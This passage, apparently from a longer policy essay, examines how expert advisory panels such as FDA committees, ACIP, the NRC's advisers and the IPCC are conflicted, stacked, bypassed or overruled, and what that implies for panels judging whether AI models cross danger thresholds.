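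*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) found that members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote in its favour. Members who also had ties to other companies showed no such bias. The earlier studies put both kinds of member in the same group, which may explain why they found no bias towards a product's maker. The 2014 study covered 1,379 members and, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016), almost 16,000 votes over 15 years.

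One possible reason for the difference is that a consultant with six clients has less to lose by displeasing one of them. Companies may also compete to hire the most respected experts, who have reputations to protect. Either way, a rule based on the total amount of money, like the FDA's, could exclude a member with several small contracts and admit one who depends on a single company.

Bias in individual votes may still rarely change a result, according to research reported in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015). In Canen and Iaryczower's data, an average of 86% of voters were on the winning side, a margin too wide for a few biased votes to matter. But a few biased votes could decide a close vote on whether an AI model has crossed a threshold.

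### The case against excluding everyone

The FDA's main argument for waivers is that the best experts are also the ones companies most want to hire. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) makes the same point and tries to estimate members' skill separately from their bias. Chan and Markou offer some support, having found that committees whose members had more money at stake had more wide-ranging discussions. They attribute this to the special knowledge of people the FDA had admitted despite a conflict. Such members may add something to the discussion, but this doesn't show that their votes are sound. A committee could hear them as witnesses and leave the voting to others.

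The effect of strictly excluding members with company ties also depends on who replaces them. Canen and Iaryczower simulated committees made up of government scientists or of researchers from top institutions, and neither change improved recommendations on every committee. Members without company ties can be biased in other ways. Newham and Midjord estimate that consumer representatives vote "yes" only if they are at least 67% sure it is right, so they treat a wrong "yes" as twice as bad as a wrong "no". For patient representatives the figure is 49%, so they treat the two errors as about equally bad. Some of these representatives are also active in groups that drug companies help to fund, and Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has paid less attention to those ties than to the scientists'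 own.

### When nobody learns the right answer

Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, wanted advice from committees but thought that full-time civil servants should decide on approval, as quoted in the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. He argued in 2023 that committees don't exist to produce "gladiator votes". The FDA had already been asking fewer committees to vote, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021. The paper also reports that questions about the same kind of decision were worded differently enough to influence votes. A tally is therefore hard to interpret without the exact question and the discussion before it.

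Judging whether a committee was right is harder still. A wrongly rejected drug usually stays off the market, like an AI model held back by a false alarm, so Chan and Markou could count only wrongful recommendations. Even a boxed warning doesn't prove that the committee judged badly, because the side effect may have been too rare to appear in any trial the committee saw.

Newham and Midjord used a statistical model to estimate that a committee member's private evidence points the wrong way 20% of the time. They inferred this rate largely from how often members agreed, and had no list of correct answers to check it against. If a misleading trial leads the whole committee to the same wrong conclusion, the model will count their agreement as a sign of good information.

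## Who appoints, dismisses and overrules expert panels

Every expert panel depends on whoever set it up, usually a government, a legislature or a company. If its founders dislike its answer, they can overrule it, stop consulting it, ask it a different question or replace its members. Overruling is the easiest of these to study, because the record then shows both the panel's answer and the one that replaced it.

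### How often the FDA overrules its committees

Two studies differ on how often the FDA disagrees with its advisory committees and on which side is usually stricter. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) covers 376 voting meetings on all kinds of medical products from 2008 to 2015. The agency went against 22% of the recommendations, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers only drugs, found 12% disagreement, and in disagreements over new drugs the FDA was usually more lenient than the committee.

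Much of the difference comes from how long the researchers waited before comparing the vote with the outcome. The 2019 study stopped after a year. The drug study made that comparison twice, and its figures for new drugs changed direction between the first and the second.

| New drugs, votes from 2010 to 2021 | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" votes that the FDA followed | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
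| "No" votes that the FDA followed | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

Among drugs the FDA approved, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a "yes" vote from its advisers and 700 days after a "no" vote. Many of the late approvals probably rested on new evidence, so they weren't all cases of the FDA overruling its advisers. But the agency seldom asked the advisers about that evidence. It brought only eight drugs back for a second vote, and approved all eight.

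A high rate of agreement doesn't show that a committee has influence. The FDA may follow its advisers because they persuade it, because they predict what it was going to do anyway, or because it has picked advisers who share its view. It has many chances to pick, since about half of the voters at a typical meeting are temporary members. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* compared temporary and permanent members at 88 meetings. The majority vote among temporary members matched the FDA's eventual action 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, a difference that could be due to chance. There is therefore no clear sign that the agency chose temporary members in those years for how they would vote.

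### Aducanumab

In November 2020, an FDA committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. One of two large trials had shown a small benefit and the other had shown none. The FDA's staff disagreed about the data. According to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*, the agency's statistical review was critical and its neurological review was glowing.

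The members could vote "yes", "no" or "uncertain". RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported one "yes", eight "no" and two "uncertain" votes on one question, and no "yes" votes on whether an early study supported aducanumab. In the vote that drew most attention, ten of the eleven members voted against the drug and the other voted "uncertain", according to WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer’s drug approval*.

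The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, concluding that its benefits outweighed its risks. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes a biological marker, in this case amyloid, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aaron Kesselheim, a committee member who had voted against the drug, complained that the question of approving it for lowering amyloid alone "was specifically excluded from discussion", BNN Bloomberg reported. The committee had voted on whether the trials showed that patients did better, not on whether lowering amyloid was enough to justify approval.

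Kesselheim resigned, as did the neurologists Joel Perlmutter and David Knopman. Knopman had taken no part in the November meeting because he had already criticised the trial results in public. With these resignations, the committee lost a third of its members from outside government. The House of Representatives and the health department then opened investigations, according to Alzforum, and in December 2022 House investigators called the approval process "rife with irregularities". Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had by then restricted its coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024.

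Later evidence gave some support to the FDA's theory about amyloid. A similar antibody, lecanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial, and in 2023 a committee unanimously agreed that the trial had confirmed its benefit. But that doesn't show that the evidence for aducanumab was good enough in 2021, or that the committee should have had no say on the argument the FDA used to approve it. An AI panel could be bypassed in the same way if it found that a model had crossed a threshold and the government then allowed the model's release because it judged the safeguards adequate, without having asked the panel about them.

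### Deciding not to ask

An agency can avoid having to overrule an expert committee by not convening one. In 2010, 55% of the drugs the FDA approved had gone to an advisory committee, but by 2021 only 6% had, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

The FDA's use of advisory committees fell again in President Trump's second term. Lawrence (2026) reports in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* that the FDA held 38 meetings across all its committees in 2024 and 14 in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* describes a nine-month gap before the meetings resumed in spring 2026.

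In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, defended the change by arguing that meetings on single drugs were redundant and took a "tremendous amount of work". He wanted committees to discuss broader questions instead, such as which outcomes a trial should measure, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. The FDA had also begun publishing its drug rejection letters, which he thought made its reasoning just as visible. Another official, speaking anonymously in March 2026, called the committees slow and costly and complained that members "do not do their homework".

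Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that a rejection letter explains a decision already made, whereas the FDA holds a meeting to get advice before it decides. Not every company welcomed the savings, either. Sydnexis, which makes an eye treatment, told Lawrence that it had spent millions preparing for a September 2025 meeting. The FDA canceled the meeting in August and rejected the treatment in October.

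Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, still consulted experts, but on panels of his own choosing. One covered hormone therapy for menopause, where he wanted the agency to remove a warning. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a research group that monitors the FDA, attended and said the public had no chance to comment or to see the materials beforehand. The FDA later asked manufacturers to remove the warnings, and Makary said the change was "based on" the panel. According to RAPS, Kesselheim and a co-author have since questioned whether such panels are lawful, because a federal statute sets rules for how agencies get advice from outside groups.

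When the FDA did consult its regular committees, it may have followed their advice less often. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a narrower count by the bank Jefferies, which found that the agency went against three of seven votes in 2025, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. The agency approved two drugs after a "no" vote and rejected one after a "yes". Seven votes are too few to establish a trend.

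Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, has since decided to restore the routine use of committees, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA’s credibility* (2026), and in September the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new members. How often the committees meet therefore depends heavily on who runs the agency. The drug centre alone had five directors in 2025, and Lawrence's sources say some supported the committees and others opposed them.

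### Choosing who votes

In July 2026, one of the revived committees had to advise on whether pharmacies could use certain peptides in made-to-order medicines. Peptides are short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote for healing wounds and losing weight. The FDA had restricted several of them over safety concerns, and its scientists reported little evidence that they were safe or effective.

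Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had long wanted the restrictions lifted. Before the meeting, his office nominated eight new members, six of whom had sold peptide products, HealthDay reported. The committee then voted 8–6 in favour of the first peptide, BPC-157. The six sellers voted "yes". The other eight voters opposed it 6–2, with only a pharmacist and a pharmacy executive in favour. Most members from universities voted "no", according to Fortune (2026). Over two days, the committee endorsed six of seven peptides (ArentFox Schiff, *The (Pep)Tides Turn*), several of them narrowly.

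The health department said the new members had passed the same ethics review as any other FDA adviser, but an ethics review doesn't check whether a committee's membership leans one way. Very few appointments can change the result of a close vote. Replacing one "yes" voter with a "no" voter would have made the BPC-157 vote a tie, and replacing two would have reversed it.

One of the "yes" voters said it was time to give the decision back to patients, doctors and pharmacists. Kennedy had made a similar argument on a podcast the year before. The committee had to judge the evidence on particular substances, whereas this argument, though respectable, is about who should decide. Appointing people who agree with a policy can turn a scientific vote into a vote on that policy, while the result still looks like expert advice.

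Appointments like Kennedy's may become more common. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House must now approve new committee members, which career staff used to do.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

In June 2025, US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines. He argued that conflicts of interest had made the committee a rubber stamp for vaccines and that only a "clean sweep" would restore public confidence. He also objected that the previous administration had appointed every member and that, without dismissals, the new one could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

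The replacements voted to weaken the recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines and for the hepatitis B vaccine given to newborns. In January 2026, the CDC also cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children. Techdirt, a blog very critical of Kennedy, saw no indication that the new committee had asked for this cut. If it hadn't, the health department bypassed a committee that its own secretary had just chosen.

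Medical groups sued, and on March 16 Judge Brian Murphy ruled against the government. The same statute that raised doubts about Makary's panels requires balanced advisory committees, and Murphy found that Kennedy had instead picked "distinctly unqualified" people. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the judge barred 13 appointees from serving, set aside the new committee's votes and blocked the cut to the childhood schedule. The government appealed only the ban on the appointees.

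At a hearing in October, the government's lawyer argued that the order had left ACIP, the federal vaccine advisory committee, without enough members to meet, and that a court might block any new appointee too. One appeal judge found it hard to know what harm the ban was meant to address, and Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that a judge couldn't tell what legal authority it rested on.

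By then ACIP had not met since the ruling. Professional societies have tried to fill its role for more than a year, according to The Cancer Letter's *Cancer vaccine policy in limbo as CDC keeps canceling advisory meetings* (2026). The law therefore gave some protection against a stacked committee, but only after nine months, and it did not produce a working committee. That would be acceptable for an AI panel only if the default rule held models back while the panel had no quorum.

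### A nuclear commissioner and a climate chair

Fixed terms and legal protection from dismissal should make a panel harder to control, but they did not stop President Trump from dismissing Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member and former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025. Commissioners serve fixed terms, and by law the president can remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these. Hanson called his dismissal contrary to the law. The White House replied that organisations are more effective when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" and that the president may remove anyone who exercises his executive authority.

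Three weeks earlier, an executive order had also targeted the commission's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. This group of engineers and scientists has reviewed reactor safety since the 1950s. The order required the commission to cut the group to the legal minimum and to send it only issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The order's justification was that the regulator tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks while ignoring how this caution harmed the country's energy and security.

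In the terms used for AI panels, the government was arguing that false alarms do more harm than the regulator had assumed. An elected president may hold that view and ask for a different standard. Cutting back the advisers is harder to justify, because fewer independent reviewers will probably find fewer faults under any standard.

Replacing a panel's chair may achieve less than it seems to. In February 2001, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Robert Watson, the IPCC's chair, replaced. Watson had spoken bluntly about climate change. The next year the US government backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who won the governments' vote by 76 to 49. His supporters argued publicly that a developing country should hold the post, since both previous chairs had come from rich ones. This was a fair argument,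 and many developing countries supported him, so the memo doesn't prove that the lobbyist's request decided the vote.

The IPCC's conclusions grew stronger under Pachauri. In its next report, in 2007, it called global warming "unequivocal" and raised its confidence that humans had caused most of the recent warming from "likely" to "very likely". An IPCC chair has limited control over the conclusions because hundreds of scientists write the reports. Each appointment matters far more on a panel of nine that votes once behind closed doors.

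### What the new AI panels can do

Governments have created several expert bodies for AI, but most of them cannot make decisions that a government would need to overrule. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has an advisory panel with members from over 30 countries and international organisations. The governments nominate the members, who only comment on drafts. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, and an independent writing team have full discretion over the content. Unlike at the IPCC, a government therefore can't veto a sentence, but the report also makes no policy recommendations and doesn't rule on whether a particular model is too dangerous.

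The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve three-year terms. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. They are to summarise the science every year without prescribing policy. The United States voted against the appointments in February 2026, but the panel went ahead anyway. However, it cannot examine a company's unreleased models unless the company or its government cooperates, and the leading American companies answer to a government that opposed the panel.

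The European Union's scientific panel has more power. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission selects up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. They can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the law's criteria for "systemic risk". The Commission can then investigate the model, impose stricter duties on its developer and ultimately restrict or withdraw it.

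Unlike FDA committees, this panel can raise the question of whether a model is dangerous without waiting for an official to ask. But the Commission chooses the members, decides whether to renew their terms and can do nothing after an alert. Ignoring an alert would still be awkward for the Commission if the public knew about the alert.

### The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft no longer needed

Companies can also create a panel by contract. For years, an agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a dispute worth billions of dollars. The companies had reportedly agreed to define AGI instead as systems able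 to earn about $100 billion in profit (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Only such a declaration could start the process. Verification would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, though some payments would still have been due. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to want the panel to confirm the claim, and Microsoft had one to want it rejected. The announcement did not name the panel's members or say how they would be chosen.

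The panel mattered for six months, until a new agreement on April 27, 2026 extended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and capped the total. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The change was probably sensible for both companies, since a date is much easier to enforce than a definition of general intelligence. But no outsider had a right to object when they removed the panel's purpose. A developer can likewise drop a safety panel that exists only because the developer agreed to it, perhaps just when an inconvenient verdict seems likely.

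### A withdrawal without a public finding

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that same month had called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

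Experts inside the government may well have assessed the Anthropic models before the department acted. Outsiders can't check, because there was no public hearing or vote by named advisers. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. When the FDA overruled its committee on aducanumab, anyone could compare the agency's reasons with the experts' objections. No such comparison is possible for the June withdrawal, so outsiders can't tell whether the government stopped a real danger or raised a false alarm, or why the models were acceptable 19 days later.

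The episode does show that political control allows fast action. The department acted at once, while a panel that needed a month to report would still have been deliberating when the models came back.

Congress is considering more formal arrangements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

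| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

All three give the power to block a model to the government rather than an outside panel. They also put the regulator in the department that acted in June, whose head the president can dismiss at will. An independent commission would have more formal protection, though Hanson's dismissal suggests that it might not have much more in practice.

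The MONITOR Act would do most to change the default rule. If a developer needs approval, a model is held back while the regulator is late or divided, but if the regulator can only block releases, the release can go ahead until it does so. The SAFE AI Act addresses the evidence problem, since evaluators inside a company can see things the company might not volunteer. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and at the current pace developers would release several generations of models in that time.

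### The case for political control

The main argument for letting politicians decide is that stopping an AI model is a policy choice, and expertise in virology or machine learning gives nobody a special right to weigh missed crossings against false alarms for everyone else. Unlike a panel, a president who gets it wrong can be voted out. Experts can also weigh the errors badly, as four FDA committees did by Canen and Iaryczower's estimates, and an agency that could never overrule them would have to act on their mistakes.

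This is a good argument for overruling panels, but a much weaker one for choosing members by their expected answers. Officials are accountable only if the public can see what they decided. When the FDA approved aducanumab despite its advisers' known objections, it had to defend the decision as its own, and Congress investigated. If the agency now lifts the restrictions on peptides, it can say that it followed its expert committee, and few people will ask who chose the committee's voting members.

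A defender of Kennedy could reply that overruling a committee is not a realistic option when the previous administration appointed every member. The press would report each disagreement as politics against science, and an elected government might give up policies it had every right to pursue. The objection is partly right, because overruling experts is politically difficult. But much of the difficulty comes from having to give reasons that hold up against the experts' reasons, and a government with good reasons should be able to do that.

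This also gives officials a motive to avoid consulting committees. Most of the fall in the share of new drugs sent to a committee came before 2021, when the White House was not yet vetting members. Similarly, if a law protected the members of an AI panel from dismissal but let officials choose when to consult them, the panel could stay independent but seldom meet.

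## Consensus and caution in IPCC reports

Governments help word the IPCC's conclusions, whereas with most expert panels they only decide whether to accept the answer. Hundreds of scientists must first agree on what the evidence shows, and then government delegates must agree on the summary that most people will read. Both steps can remove information policymakers need, though they tend to remove different information.

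### From outline to approved summary

A full IPCC assessment has three main reports, on climate science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it, followed by a synthesis. Governments approve an outline of each report before writing begins. De Pryck and Hulme (2022) note in *Part IV* of a book on the IPCC that some governments have objected to terms such as "fossil fuel" even at this stage.

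Governments also propose the scientists, based on merit and geography, and 12 to 15 of them work on each chapter, according to *Defogging Climate Change Communication*. They write three drafts. Outside experts and governments comment, and review editors make sure the authors deal with every comment. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* reports 782 authors, 66,000 articles and almost 200,000 review comments, or about 250 per author.

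IPCC authors attach standard terms to their findings. Their "confidence" in a finding, from "very low" to "very high", depends on how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. When they can estimate a probability, they use a second scale, on which "very likely" means above 90%, "likely" above 66% and "unlikely" below 33%. This stops two chapters from using one word for different probabilities, but the categories are wide. An AI panel that used this scale to call it "unlikely" that a system had crossed a danger line could mean 2% or 30%, which may call for opposite decisions.

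Finally, delegates meet the authors, usually for a week, and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. A sentence passes once nobody objects. If delegates object, the chair sends them to a smaller meeting to find a compromise. If that fails, the IPCC can record the disagreement in a footnote, or the governments can agree to delete the passage.

The authors have some power in these meetings. The summary has to match the underlying report, and changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the synthesis report in the 2013–14 assessment, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice but compromised after the authors threatened to resign.

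### Why the IPCC wants agreement

Agreement among scientists is supposed to give the IPCC authority. According to the reasoning Hulme (2022) sets out in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, careful people with the same evidence should reach the same conclusion, so open disagreement suggests that they haven't finished the work or have let their values influence their judgment.

Agreement among governments has a different purpose. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it in later climate negotiations, though it can still qualify its approval. In 2018, the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the minutes record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

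Neither purpose requires hiding disagreement. Hulme argues that officially recognising minority views can add to a scientific body's authority by showing that its procedure was fair, much as a court's ruling still counts when a judge dissents. The IPCC's rules allow minority reports on its summaries, but hardly anyone writes one.

### How agreement shortens the tail

Suppose ten experts estimate how bad some harm will be. Seven think it will almost certainly be between 1 and 10, and three think it could reach 100. All ten accept that any value from 1 to 10 is possible, so if the group publishes only the values everyone accepts, its range will be 1 to 10.

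Now suppose the three worried experts each see a 20% chance of a harm above 10, and the other seven each see a 1% chance. The average probability is 6.7%. If harms above 10 average 50 and the rest average 5.5, about 40% of the expected harm lies outside the published range. Adding experts doesn't help, because an eleventh expert can narrow the range that everyone accepts but can't widen it.

This kind of agreement trims both ends of a range. If one expert had thought the harm might be as low as 0.1, the group would have dropped that estimate too. But many harms can turn out far worse than the usual estimate and only slightly better, so most of the range the group drops is at the dangerous end.

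### The ice left out of the 2007 range

If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, it could raise the world's seas by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. Ice sheets lose ice mainly by melting at the surface and by flowing into the sea. While preparing the 2007 report, IPCC authors could calculate surface melting reasonably well. But satellites and field studies had shown parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than the models of ice flow predicted. Some experts thought this was a temporary fluctuation, while many others began to doubt the models.

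*Climate change prediction*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, describes four options the IPCC had for projecting sea-level rise. It could use the models and warn readers about them, publish several rough estimates side by side, call its figures a probable lower limit, or leave out any future acceleration of the ice flow. It chose the last option and added only a small amount to represent the flow continuing at about its recent rate. The published range for sea-level rise by 2100 was 18 to 59 centimetres, with a caveat about what it omitted. The IPCC wrote that there was "no consensus" on the long-term future of the Antarctic ice.

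Their reasons were respectable. The rough estimates were new and had not passed peer review by the deadline, although the authors had seen some of the results. Several authors, including Susan Solomon, who co-chaired the physical science group, later said in interviews that they had made the best judgment possible with the information they had. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, who studied the episode in 2012, attributed the judgment more to the IPCC's rules for handling uncertainty and to which scientists happened to be in the group.

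Each published sentence may have been defensible, but an official planning sea walls would probably remember "59 centimetres" and forget the caveat. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues had argued in 2007 that, for governments, consensus was "no longer as critical" as "a full exploration of uncertainty".

Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall tried a structured elicitation of ice sheet specialists instead, using Cooke's performance weights. The median estimate, published in 2013, was that the ice sheets would add 29 centimetres to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84 centimetres. A larger exercise in 2019, which assumed 5°C of warming, gave a median of 51 centimetres and a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. The ice sheets alone could therefore add more than the top of the IPCC's 2007 range for all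 causes combined.

These specialists had several more years of observations than were available for the 2007 report, and nobody will know until 2100 how well they did. But they showed that experts without a trustworthy model can still estimate how bad things might get and how likely that is.

The IPCC has since changed its practice. Its guidance for the 2013–14 assessment encouraged authors to report the extremes of a distribution as well as the middle. In 2021, governments approved a summary stating that a sea level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. A consensus group can evidently report extreme outcomes if its rules encourage it.

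### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues argue that the ice sheet case is part of a pattern in which scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, and restrained conclusions are also less likely to draw outside attacks.

An episode at NASA in 1992 shows how strong the second motive can be. Its scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying form of chlorine over the Arctic and warned that an ozone hole could open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole formed. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable attack on scientists for understating a danger.

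Their main evidence comes from earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank faster than in any of the models used for the 2007 report. No IPCC projection had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

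Temperature projections did better. Those in the first report, from 1990, were too high, and those in the next three were broadly in line with observations. This is some evidence against the theory, because the public watches temperature most closely, so fear of seeming alarmist should affect those projections most. A simpler explanation is that scientists had good models of warming but poor models of ice, and left out what they couldn't model. They would then underestimate the danger even if they had no aversion to drama.

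The evidence is also weaker than the number of examples suggests. Brysse and colleagues relied on a handful of reviews, two of which used much of the same data, and they concede that these cover a small share of all climate projections. Oppenheimer also co-wrote the 2007 critique, the 2012 study of the ice sheet decision and the paper with Brysse, so the three are not independent. And some IPCC errors overstate the danger. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* recounts that the 2007 report contained a false prediction that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within about 25 years.

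A newer study seems to contradict the theory directly. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of claims in which one restated the other for a wider audience. In all six assessments, the summaries for policymakers leaned towards the more severe end of the ranges in the longer technical summaries. Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* reports that the average shift was between 4% and 13% of the largest possible shift. Pielke, a long-standing critic of how the IPCC uses emissions scenarios, concludes that the study refutes Brysse and colleagues.

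I don't think the two findings conflict, because the studies measure different things. Galiani and colleagues compared one IPCC text with another, while Brysse and colleagues compared projections with the real climate. Authors can leave the worst outcomes out of a range and then emphasise the upper part of what remains, which doesn't correct the omission. This may have happened in the 2007 assessment, which had the largest shift towards severity and also left out faster ice flow.

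### What governments changed

The scientists made the ice sheet decision themselves. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments to find out how governments change a text. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. In the one summary they followed closely, they counted 886 changes. Its authors had made 598 before the approval meeting, mostly in response to written comments, and the other 288 came at the meeting. The changes were most often meant to improve clarity and scientific rigour.

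Mach and colleagues found revealing cuts, but they may have judged the changes generously, because they had held IPCC posts and chose the summary they knew best. Their word count also gives a harmless example the same weight as a vital finding.

| Passage in the 2013–14 assessment | Words in draft | Words in final version |
|---|---|---|
| Observed warming | 132 | 217 |
| Total emissions and policy targets | 145 | 275 |
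| International cooperation on cutting emissions | 677 | 233 |
| Box in the synthesis on the climate treaty's goal of avoiding dangerous change | 156 | 0 |

Governments also removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. The figures were sensitive because countries were then negotiating the Paris Agreement and could have used them to argue about who should pay.

The passage on total emissions was controversial too. It included the carbon budget, the idea that warming depends on all the carbon dioxide humans have ever emitted. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it in 2013, and it was reportedly the last part of that summary to pass (*Changing climate change*). The authors had prepared for resistance, and the passage nearly doubled in length.

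Findings about the physical climate therefore seem to survive government approval better than findings about countries' responsibilities. At the 2021 meeting, Saudi Arabia objected to calling human influence on the climate unequivocal. The governments kept the word but applied it to the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the "climate system". In 2023, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia resisted and the line was left out.

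### A timetable nobody can agree on

The IPCC completed its first assessment in 1990 and its second in 1995. The next three each took six or seven years, and the sixth, completed in 2023, took nine. Work on the seventh began in July 2023, and governments agreed the following January to publish its synthesis in 2029 (Keating, 2026, *Q&A*). Governments still haven't agreed when to publish the three main reports, although the authors are already drafting them.

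The dispute is over whether to finish all three reports in time for the global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a climate summit in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want to meet that deadline. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. They argue that a rushed schedule would harm scientific rigour and leave poorer countries too little time to review the drafts. Their concern is reasonable, since the IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025, but some of these countries also export a great deal of oil.

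At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

| Option | Climate science | Impacts | Limiting climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
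| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even the fastest options would deliver only one report before then. The other two could still inform the political talks at the end of the year.

The Addis Ababa meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable, and governments also failed to agree on a budget (Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, 2026). They resumed online in December and approved money for 2027, but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the climate science group, called the IPCC's press release "optimistic", even "misleading", because work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

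Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said in April that the reports could be finished by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later date have secured one without persuading anyone. Under a consensus rule, anyone who prefers the default outcome can get it by continuing to disagree.

### From a range to a yes or no

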